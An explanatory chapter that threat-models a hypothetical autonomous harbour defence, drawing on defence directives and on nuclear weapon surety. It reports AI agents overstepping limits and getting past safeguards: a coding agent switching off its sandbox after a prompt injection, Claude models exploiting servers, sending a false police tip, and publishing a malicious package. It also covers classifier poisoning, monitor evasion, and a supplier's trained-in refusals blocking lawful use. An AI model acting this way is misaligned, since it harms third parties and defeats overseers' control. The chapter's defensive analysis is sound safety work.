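The harbour team can now check its model against the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive's definition of failure lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy actions, and unanticipated situations. For each cause, the team should be able to point to a path in its model or explain why there isn't one.

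Decoys matter a great deal because the draft permission allows only two interceptors. An enemy could send two empty hulls and then a third boat full of explosives, and the system would have nothing left to fire even though it had followed its rules throughout. Under faulty interaction, the team might find that the labels of two nearby tracks overlap on the screen and the operator confirms the wrong one. Infiltration of the supply chain could mean that someone altered the launcher's software before delivery. That threat needs its own analysis, as do the weaknesses of learned components.

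The directive's list is not meant to be exhaustive, and two omissions matter for the harbour. One is the disloyal insider, such as a guard who turns the key to disable the launcher just before an attack. The other is software that correctly carries out a bad requirement. The *STPA Handbook* describes a pilot who, as part of a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, and the software was designed to substitute a missile in a better position, so it fired a live one even though the code had no errors and no part was broken.

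Civilian security methods have wider gaps. The UK Ministry of Defence divides a military capability into eight elements: training, equipment, personnel, information, doctrine, organisation, infrastructure and logistics. Johnson and Karafili checked three popular threat models against these elements. They judged that STRIDE covers only information well, covers four other elements in part, and typically misses personnel, organisation and logistics. In their assessment, OCTAVE, which starts from an organisation's most important assets, covers two elements well and the rest in part. The Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into seven phases, covers three well and two in part.

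In the harbour, any of those three gaps in STRIDE could let a boat through. The operator might have been awake for 20 hours, nobody might be sure who is allowed to order the guard to turn the key, or the replacement interceptors might be on a lorry two days away.

Johnson and Karafili propose a framework that also works back from the harm. Analysts first define the capability and the compromises they will not accept, then list the people, processes and technology the capability depends on, and only then apply STRIDE or another model. Johnson and Karafili score their framework as covering all eight elements, but this is largely because analysts using it are instructed to consider all eight. The gaps they identify in the civilian models look real, but the framework's benefit is still untested, since their worked example is conceptual and they have yet to collect feedback from defence users.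 They did not assess STPA, which can cover training and organisation if the team includes commanders in the control loop it draws.

### Likelihood and an enemy who adapts

Many risk assessments rate each threat by its likelihood and the harm it would do. Critics object that these ratings mean little against an attacker who looks for the weakest point and adapts when the defence changes.

Treating jamming as a chance radio failure could make the harbour's estimate too low by a factor of 1,000. If boats attack once a year, and weather and worn parts take the link down 0.1% of the time, multiplying the two gives one attack during an outage every 1,000 years. If the attackers have a working jammer, they would take the link down each time they attack, so it would happen once a year.

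Estimates can be badly wrong even without an enemy. The *STPA Handbook* cites an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The handbook argues that such calculations treat failures as random, and that software and people do not fail at random.

Teams without data tend to rate threats in words rather than numbers. Sahay and colleagues rated most of the threats to their ship "medium", and describe the ratings in their STRIDE analysis as "very much subjective". They rated an attack that sends the ship off course or into a collision as "low", partly because the crew would be looking out of the window, but an attacker could wait for fog.

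The best reply to the critics is to drop only the estimate of whether the enemy will try. The harbour team can assume that the enemy jams the link and measure in trials how often a boat then gets through. This fits the directive, which calls for confidence that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Ordinary probabilities are still useful for parts that fail at random, such as a rocket motor that sometimes doesn't ignite.

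The team also needs a way to decide what to fix first. Shaked and Reich score each threat by its impact and its difficulty for the attacker. Jamming a radio link might need only a transmitter and a place to put it, while forging a digitally signed confirmation would be much harder. Sahay and colleagues note that none of their three methods accounts for the attacker's skill or how easy a component is to attack, so the analyst has to add both.

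This reply still depends partly on likelihood, because someone has to decide which countermeasures are "realistic and practicable", and that is partly a guess about what the enemy will do. Difficulty also changes over time. Systems from Israel Aerospace Industries often stay in service for 10 to 20 years, according to Shaked and Reich, and Huang and colleagues conclude from their research review that a threat model made early in development is unlikely to anticipate the methods attackers will use later. So a difficulty score needs a date, and someone has to revisit it.

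### Assumptions and requirements

The form that Mbaka and Tuma gave their students had a column for assumptions, and the harbour's threat model should have one too. The analysis so far assumes that no boat is faster than 50 metres a second, that the radar keeps working while the enemy jams the radio, and that the enemy does not know about the ten-minute limit. Each entry should name a person who watches for signs that the assumption is no longer true. One report of a faster boat would be enough to show that the first assumption no longer holds.

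Under the directive, a weapon that has passed senior review must pass it again if the expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the original approval covered. The team can tell when that has happened only if it wrote down which countermeasures it expected. Keeping that record current is hard. In *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, a survey of connected and automated vehicles, Czekster (2025) warns that a threat model may be obsolete by the time somebody finishes updating it. He adds that organisations rarely share their models, mainly for fear of helping attackers. The harbour's owners have the same reason for secrecy, since their threat model describes how to get past the defence.

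The last step is to turn threats into requirements. In Shaked and Reich's method, the analyst attaches each threat to a part of the system, chooses a control for it, and writes that control as a requirement for whoever builds the part. Some teams stop before this step. The largest model Shaked and Reich reported had about 900 components and 30 threats but no controls, because the project left them for possible future work.

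The harbour's requirement for a forged confirmation might be that the launcher "shall reject any confirmation without a valid signature". The same signature check would apply to a forged "cancel". The requirement for jamming is that the system "shall engage an attack boat within 80 seconds of detection while the link is jammed". This conflicts with the requirement in the first row of the "engage" table if the jamming starts before the operator has confirmed the boat.

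## Add threats from learned components, AI agents and suppliers

So far, people have written every rule that the harbour's software follows. The speed threshold in the draft rule cannot distinguish a K3 Scout from a racing powerboat, so the owners might buy a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. This one is a classifier, trained on thousands of camera images of boats, that sorts new images into "attack craft" and "other".

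The classifier might well tell a Scout from a powerboat, but nobody can compare its rule with the specification because the rule isn't written down. The owners might later add an AI agent to read shipping notices and help plan the defence. The threat model then needs four more entries.

| What goes wrong | Assumption that fails | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy changes how a boat looks to the sensors | A boat that the classifier calls harmless is harmless | One sensor's classification shall never cause or prevent a launch by itself |
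| Somebody corrupts the training images | The training images show real boats with honest labels | The owners shall trace every training image to its source, and test with images the supplier has never handled |
| Conditions differ from those in training | The channel today resembles the training images | A separate instrument shall detect when conditions leave the tested range, and the system shall then switch to a stated default |
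| An agent pursues its task around a restriction | A program that meets a block will stop | The agent shall stop and report, and shall not seek another route to the same result |

### Fooling the classifier

Attacks that work in a laboratory often do worse on real products. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall the success rates were much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars keep a sign in memory for a while after recognising it.

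Suppose the harbour software had a similar memory and kept treating a boat as an attack craft after labelling it as one in a single image. An enemy would then have to fool the classifier in every image to hide a boat, but would need only one mistake to make the system fire at a ferry. The engineers could require the same label in ten consecutive images. That would protect the ferry, but it would use up some of the 80 seconds and make it easier to hide the boat.

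Checking the camera against the radar makes both deceptions harder, but the two sensors will sometimes disagree. The specification has to define whether the system fires when they do, and that decision again brings the duty to act into conflict with the duty to check.

Poisoning, the corruption of training data, is harder to find by testing. A poisoned classifier can label every ordinary boat correctly and fail only when a boat carries a mark the attacker chose. It would pass the harbour's trials unless one of the test boats carried that mark. Tracing the training images to their sources reduces the risk, as do limits the classifier can't alter, such as the closed channel and the maximum of two interceptors.

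The third entry in the table needs no enemy at all. Low sun, fog or an unfamiliar hull can all produce images unlike those in training, and a classifier can be confident and wrong. Even the mix of traffic matters. Suppose the supplier tests with equal numbers of attack craft and civilian boats, and the classifier is right 99% of the time about each. If 10,000 civilian boats and one attack craft use the real channel in a year, it will wrongly flag about

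10,000 × 0.01 = 100 civilian boats.

Only about one in a hundred flagged boats would be an enemy. The operator can reject the rest while the link works, but nobody can when the link is down and the draft rule applies. Closing the channel would reduce the number of boats at risk, but an enemy with a jammer can choose to block the link when traffic is heavy.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

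The agent in this example reads notices, weather reports and messages from ships, then recommends which channel to close. Its language model receives the agent's instructions and this material as one stream of text, so someone who writes a notice can insert an instruction into it, an attack known as prompt injection. A digital signature doesn't solve this, since it shows who sent the notice but not whether the text is safe to act on.

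Most of the recent evidence comes from programming agents. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher asked an agent made by the AI company Anthropic to summarise a web page. The agent ran an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic said the agent was working as designed.

The 80% is the highest rate, but a lower one would be little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

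1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a second experiment, in which the firm Forever Security tested the browsers inside five AI programming tools and found a way out of each. In Cursor, a web page hid a command for the agent, and the user approved it with one keypress. A sandbox, which limits what a program can access, blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

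At the harbour, if the agent can edit the authority table, a sentence in a shipping notice might change whom the system may fire at. The specification should require that no text the agent reads can widen its permissions, and engineers should enforce this by never giving the agent the credentials to change them.

Approving requests by keypress can also become automatic. Forever's Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" when a tool asks whether to trust a project, because the tool is useless otherwise. A harbour operator who has to approve dozens of routine requests from an agent may develop the same habit, and the system would still meet its verify-first requirement on paper.

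Anthropic and Microsoft declined reports from Forever, saying the user had already agreed to trust the project, though Anthropic accepted another firm's report filed a day later. The companies and the researchers disagreed about where the trust boundary was. A buyer who builds such a tool into a dangerous system needs to know which attacks the supplier considers the customer's responsibility.

### What the threat catalogues add

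Several organisations publish catalogues of threats to AI. MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit research organisation, arranges attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage and includes case studies. A team can use it to fill in the lower branches of an attack tree. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, revised in 2025, gives attacks standard names and sorts them by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Knowing what access and knowledge an attack requires can help a team judge how difficult it would be.

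OWASP, a non-profit software security group, published a list of the top ten security risks for AI agents in December 2025. Several would be easy to miss using STRIDE alone. An attacker can plant a false entry in an agent's memory that affects its decisions weeks later. In the harbour, a message could plant the false memory that "grey boats in the north channel are hostile", and the agent could keep that memory after the message is gone. One agent's error can also spread to other agents that rely on it, and people may accept an agent's fluent explanation without checking it.

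Some failures have no attacker. Case studies from Anthropic's alignment researchers include agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human proxy. The researchers offer these cases as concrete starting points for otherwise abstract threat models. Because agents have altered records, the harbour's agent shouldn't be able to edit the log that investigators would read after a wrongful launch.

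The government is still developing its guidance. The White House's June 2026 memorandum, which also ordered the update to the weapons directive, gave officials 120 days to produce baseline security practices for AI and standard methods for testing it. Some of those methods may be classified.

All these catalogues have the same weakness as the 500-threat list from the previous section, because the harbour's team can't learn from them what the agent is connected to. Memory poisoning is a nuisance in a program that drafts the duty roster but could kill a ferry's passengers in one that recommends targets.

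### An agent that works around a block

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

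In most of these cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one test, a university's public analysis tool returned an error. The model found a weakness in the university's server, used it to run commands there, and completed its calculations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes another test, in which a model had to work out where a photograph was taken. It could not click through a government property map as a person would, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly.

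Two cases involving a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, are closer to the harbour's problem. In the first, the instructions told the model to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times anyway because, as Search Engine Journal reports, it expected another confirmation page. An agent in the harbour could make the same mistake by sending "engage" on the assumption that someone could still refuse. The designers therefore have to make the irreversible step require something the agent does not hold, such as the operator's signed confirmation.

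In the second case, the model doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam. The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. No list of prohibited actions will cover everything an agent might try, which is a good reason to list permitted actions and refuse all others, as the harbour's authority table does.

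Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which should worry anyone whose specification contains a contradiction. If the harbour's agent has orders to stop every attack boat and to fire only after confirmation, a failed communications link makes its task impossible. The agent might then hold fire or reuse a stored confirmation for an earlier boat, and its owners would have left that choice to it without realising.

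These were tests and office tasks, and the report does not measure how often agents in general behave this way. Anthropic's September assessment is a closer study of four more serious incidents, comprising seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

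In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

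Explicit limits therefore seem to help, at least with some models, but they aren't enough alone. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the figure to the real world.

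That caution matters for weapons because crews train on the equipment they fight with. An agent that mistakes a real operation for an exercise could launch a weapon at a real boat. A physical switch that the agent cannot operate should determine whether the launcher is live, whatever the agent concludes about its surroundings.

The harbour's specification can now include a rule for the agent:

> If an action needs a permission, message or reading that is missing, the agent shall stop that action, report what is missing, and not seek the same result by another route.

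A written rule to stop when blocked matters because the agent is already explicitly told to complete its task. Without that rule, an agent that bypasses a block has met every requirement it was given, and testers have no grounds for failing it.

The engineers then need something outside the agent to enforce the rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The September assessment found that monitors of this kind reliably caught the earlier behaviour. A different monitor, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A second program that checks the harbour agent's targets should therefore use the radar and camera data directly rather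 than rely on the agent's account.

This rule is a verify-first requirement, so an enemy can still exploit it by jamming the link. Ending the task is usually harmless in an office, but in the harbour the owners have to decide what takes over when the agent stops.

### The supplier as a threat, and the customer as a threat

The owners of the harbour will probably buy the classifier and the agent from a company that can update, restrict or withdraw them. The White House's memorandum treats that power as a danger and requires national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

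The clause covers what a supplier could do, whatever its intentions. The harbour's team treated jamming the same way when it stopped estimating whether the enemy would try it. The defence should therefore keep working if the supplier switches off its servers, and no update should reach the launcher until the owners have tested and approved it.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) observes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops the earlier requirements for several layers of review before deployment. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026),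 from the US privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum supports civil liberties in words only. With fewer higher-level reviews, the harbour's own design review would have to catch more problems.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had already raised the issue of supplier control before the memorandum appeared. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic agree to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using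 it in department work.

Anthropic's threat model includes the customer. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops and need guardrails that do not yet exist. It says the Pentagon did not accept its offer to work together on making such systems more reliable. Anthropic said in a public statement that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. In an earlier statement, it called the planned designation legally unsound and a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government.

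Both sides have a good engineering case. Makers of dangerous equipment routinely state the conditions under which it is safe, and a supplier that believes its model will misidentify targets has good reason to forbid its use for targeting. The supplier may also know more than the customer about how the model fails. But Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into the model, and a customer cannot inspect those the way it can read a contract. Suppose the harbour's agent refuses a lawful request during an attack because the request resembles something its supplier prohibits. The boat would get through even though the authority table permitted the action and the operator wanted it.

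Two courts reached different results under different laws, and neither ruling settles whether a model like Claude would be safe in a weapon. On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside a parallel designation because its statute requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" and did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. The majority found no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it disagreed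 and was considering further review.

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. The terms OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. How much this rules out depends on the policy. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each shot. OpenAI says a later change in policy would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed.

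OpenAI also said that it would supply its models only through the cloud and keep its own safety software running. Cloud hosting limits the use of these models in weapons that have lost their connection, because a jammed launcher that cannot reach its operator probably cannot reach a remote model either. A model could still choose targets for weapons that have a connection. If OpenAI's software can block a request, the company keeps some of the power that the memorandum, issued about three months later, says no supplier should have.

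The harbour's threat model can include both the danger that the supplier withdraws, alters or restricts the model and the danger that the owners use it in conditions where it is unreliable. Some requirements address both: the supplier discloses every known restriction and tested limit before acceptance, the owners keep a frozen copy of the approved version, and the harbour has a defence that works without the model. These requirements would not settle whether a company should sell a model for weapons that fire without human approval, but they would reveal the disagreement before anybody depends on the answer.

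An emergency off switch is harder to agree on. If the supplier discovers that the classifier's training data were poisoned, it may want to disable every copy immediately. Under the memorandum's policy, the supplier should not be able to disable a system that a mission depends on. The owners could control the switch and require the supplier to warn them at once, but then the classifier stays in service until someone at the harbour reads the warning and acts on it.

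## Write the duty to act and the duty to withhold as a pair: the nuclear example

Designers of nuclear weapons have worked on the contradiction in the harbour case since the 1950s. They call it the "always/never" problem because a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never go off otherwise. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that the two duties conflict because every part engineers add to prevent an accidental explosion can also fail and leave a dud when somebody needs the weapon.

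Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* reports the terms that US missile crews use. "Positive control" is the ability to launch on the President's order despite any obstacle, and "nuclear surety" is the ability to prevent a launch without that order. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) called, in a single statement of purpose, for measures to ensure authorised use and prevent unauthorised use. It also counted "denial of authorized use" as a threat, which is what the jammer in the harbour causes.

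### Four standards about withholding

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) requires "positive measures" to:

- keep a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion in an accident or after a crew has jettisoned it
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without a proper order
- prevent anyone or anything from doing so by mistake, in normal conditions and in credible accidents
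- prevent unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon

No standard requires the weapon to work, so a warhead full of concrete would meet all four. The duty to act appears only as an exception in the second standard, which allows for war orders. Elsewhere, the instruction calls for a reliable nuclear force and forbids decisions about any one of safety, security or control that ignore the effect on the other two.

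An official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* said the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new version also covers digital threats, but the changes take effect only once the department and the armed services publish rules to implement them.

The evidence for the duty to act comes from a separate set of tests. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes how US Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon. The tests include simulated launches twice a year. But the command does not combine this probability with the reliability of the weapons, so the overall probability that an order would succeed is unknown. If crews succeeded 95% of the time and weapons 90% of the time (invented figures), an order would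 succeed about 86% of the time, provided the failures were independent.

For the duty to withhold, a 1996 Department of Defense manual calls for one analysis of unauthorised launch and another of inadvertent launch. The unauthorised-launch analysis starts as soon as there is enough design data, and engineers update it as the weapon changes. A harbour team could divide the work the same way, but somebody should also compare the results.

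The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) paired the duty to act with the duty to withhold for the Minuteman, a nuclear missile about to enter service. The reviewers rated five versions of its launch controls in separate columns for the period before a conflict and the period after an attack. The versions that best prevented accidental launch were only marginal at launching selected missiles after an attack, because they depended on every launch centre surviving. The reviewers recommended one of them anyway, and proposed a completely new control system for later missiles.

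They also believed that the Air Force could have included all their safety features two or three years earlier. The command that would operate the missiles had contributed to the early design reviews, but not the Defense Department or the President's science advisers, who would have asked for different things.

### The limits of 1968

Until the late 1960s, US agencies calculated the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion in different ways. According to Weaver, some assumed that an accident had already happened, while others multiplied by the chance of an accident. An early military study proposed a maximum of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs, but one in 125 years for atomic bombs. It assumed that the public would tolerate such explosions about as often as major natural disasters.

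Then two bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed, one near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and the other near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered radioactive material. On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the weapons' builders, set limits in a letter. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, and Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, both quote it. The commonly cited figures are correct:

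- 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per accident or exposure to abnormal conditions

Both limits apply before the weapon receives its "pre-arm" signal, and they cover only component malfunctions, not the chance that a person gives a mistaken or malicious order.

The second limit takes the accident as given, much as the harbour team takes the jamming as given. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents. If each had involved one weapon that only just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about

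32 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 31,000.

The actual risk was probably higher, since these weapons were older than the design approach that followed the letter.

The letter's definitions also limit the duty to act. "Normal" conditions are those in which the weapon must remain fully reliable, and "abnormal" ones are those in which nobody expects it to. After a crash or a fire, the weapon must still not explode, but it no longer has to work, so much of the contradiction between the two duties disappears.

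The harbour's owners can use the same device for a fire in the launcher but not for a jammed link, because classing jamming as abnormal would mean giving up the defence.

### What each safeguard costs

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. Weaver cites a later memo in which an engineer at Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. That bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and the fall damaged or activated the other three. Some of the mechanisms worked by sensing conditions such as acceleration, which an accident can also produce.

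Sandia's engineers later found that fire could make circuit boards and switches behave unpredictably. They responded with barriers, strong links and weak links. The barriers keep stray energy away from the parts that cause detonation. A strong link is a switch in the barrier that stays in its safe position even when destroyed. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the arrangement to a vault in which each door opens to its own signal.

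That signal is a complex pattern that a fault, a fire or lightning is very unlikely to produce. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) describes its purpose as "unambiguous communication of intent". The weapon does not store the pattern until the crew deliberately arms it.

A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early in an accident. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel combination lock. In a fire, the ice cream must melt long before the lock softens.

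Two further safeguards limit what people can do. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, describes permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the correct codes. The two-person rule stops anyone from acting alone. A U.S. Air Force instruction requires units to mark "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

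| Safeguard | Duty it serves | What it costs the other duty |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link | Withhold | Another switch has to work when an order comes |
| Unique signal | Withhold | A wrong pattern can lock the weapon permanently |
| Weak link | Withhold | The weapon is useless after a fire, even if somebody needs it |
| Use-control code | Withhold | A crew with a genuine order but no code cannot act |
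| Two-person rule | Withhold | One dead, absent or unwilling person can block an authorised action |

All five serve the same duty, which helps explain why the armed forces resisted some of them. In the late 1950s the Army objected to an extra safety switch on missile warheads because it would reduce reliability. By 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended their approach, only half of the US stockpile had it.

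Weaver gives no figure for the reliability lost. Suppose each strong link opened 999 times in 1,000 when it should, and wrongly in one accident in 1,000. Two in a row would work 99.8% of the time on a proper order, and both would open wrongly in only one accident in a million, so the gain in safety would far outweigh the loss of reliability.

Engineers also multiply the two devices' failure probabilities to argue that a weapon meets the 1968 limit, because showing by test that one device fails only once in a million times would take more units than anyone will build. The multiplication is valid only if the two devices fail independently, and at Goldsboro a single event bypassed three safeguards at once.

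The 1961 reviewers doubted that people fail independently either. Crews who live and work in the same conditions may make the same mistake, and the reviewers noted that hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. They also had little faith in the tiny probabilities that engineers had calculated for the missile. They thought the chance that the engineers had overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much higher.

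Personnel screening serves both duties. The Air Force screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons, and Wiese reports that the screening is meant to remove people who might launch without an order as well as people who might refuse a genuine one.

### When some of the approvers are dead

The two members of a Minuteman crew must turn their keys together. At one preserved launch centre the switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. The two turns count as one vote, and the missile needs a second vote from another crew, on the ground or in an aircraft.

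A squadron in the 1961 design had five launch centres. Suppose each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly voting to launch in a given period, and each centre has an even chance of surviving an attack. Both probabilities are invented, and the table assumes that crews fail independently.

| Votes needed | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance that enough crews survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 97% |
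| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 81% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 50% |
| 5 | 1 in a million billion | 3% |

If a launch requires two votes, there are ten possible pairs of crews, so the chance of a wrongful launch is about 10 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00001. Requiring all five votes would almost eliminate wrongful launches, but an enemy could then prevent the squadron from launching by destroying any one centre.

The 1961 design also let a crew send an "inhibit" order that put the missiles on hold. A disloyal crew could have used it to block an authorised launch, so the design let a second launch order from another centre start the countdown anyway. According to Wiese, several launch centres can still override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

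There is a 16% chance that exactly one crew survives, and if a launch requires two votes, that crew can do nothing. The 1961 design let a lone crew launch after a six-hour delay. In peacetime, the other four crews would have had that time to notice and send an inhibit order, but after a devastating attack, no other crew would be left to send one.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the other crews fail to stop a wrongful order within six hours. The rule then adds 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005 to the chance of a wrongful launch, raising it from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 67,000. The rule also raises the chance that somebody can eventually carry out a genuine order from 81% to 97%.

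The delay works without anyone needing to know whether the other crews are dead. The 1961 U.S. Air Force report also describes a proposal to remove the delay. The surviving centre would ask all the others for their status and could launch at once if none replied. That would be faster, but a cut cable can also prevent a reply. The harbour's draft permission has the same flaw, since it gives the launcher more authority after five seconds without contact.

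A more recent US arrangement still requires someone to order a launch, though it is easy to mistake for automatic launch. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that missile crews must answer a prompt every six hours. If they don't respond within ten minutes, the system starts to look for orders from a command aircraft, but it still needs a valid launch code. Losing the crew therefore changes who can send the order.

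### Perimeter and human control

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Published accounts broadly agree on the outline. Leaders or senior officers would switch it on in a crisis. If an attack then cut off the top command, small rockets could fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The accounts differ on who or what would decide to launch those rockets. The War Zone quotes a 1993 *New York Times* story in which sensors detect a nuclear attack on Moscow, the system detects a break in communications, and it then signals the rockets itself. The journalist David Hoffman said in 2009 that three duty officers in a deep bunker would decide. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a 2009 magazine article that says whoever is on duty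 would decide, possibly a 25-year-old junior officer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises the same article as leaving the decision to a single man, so those two versions count as one source.

West Hawaii Today (2012) also refers to a handful of duty officers making the decision, in its account of the career of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. It seems more likely that people were involved than that the whole process was automatic, but the system is secret and the public evidence is mostly interviews.

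In Hoffman's account, Perimeter was meant to let a leader who received an uncertain warning switch it on and wait, instead of launching immediately for fear of being dead in ten minutes. The drawback was that a few officers, cut off from everyone above them, might have to decide whether to launch. Yarynich thought it utter stupidity to keep the system secret, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

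The harbour's draft permission resembles Perimeter. In both, a senior person grants authority in advance, which takes effect when contact is lost and sensors indicate an attack. But the harbour's version has no equivalent of Perimeter's duty officers. The launcher fires unless the guard turns a key to stop it.

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction makes the President the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

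These political commitments would be hard to test because they do not specify how long the human must have to decide or how much of the information may come from software. The two-person rule constrains the crews who carry out an order, but the President has sole authority to give one and needs nobody's agreement. The 1961 reviewers had already asked what safety measures applied to the people above the launch officers.

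### What the harbour can borrow

The harbour's two opening requirements could become a pair:

> **Act:** When an operator's confirmation or a standing permission applies, the system shall stop the attack boat, whether or not the link works.
>
> **Withhold:** When neither applies, the system shall not launch, regardless of any failure, fire or forgery.

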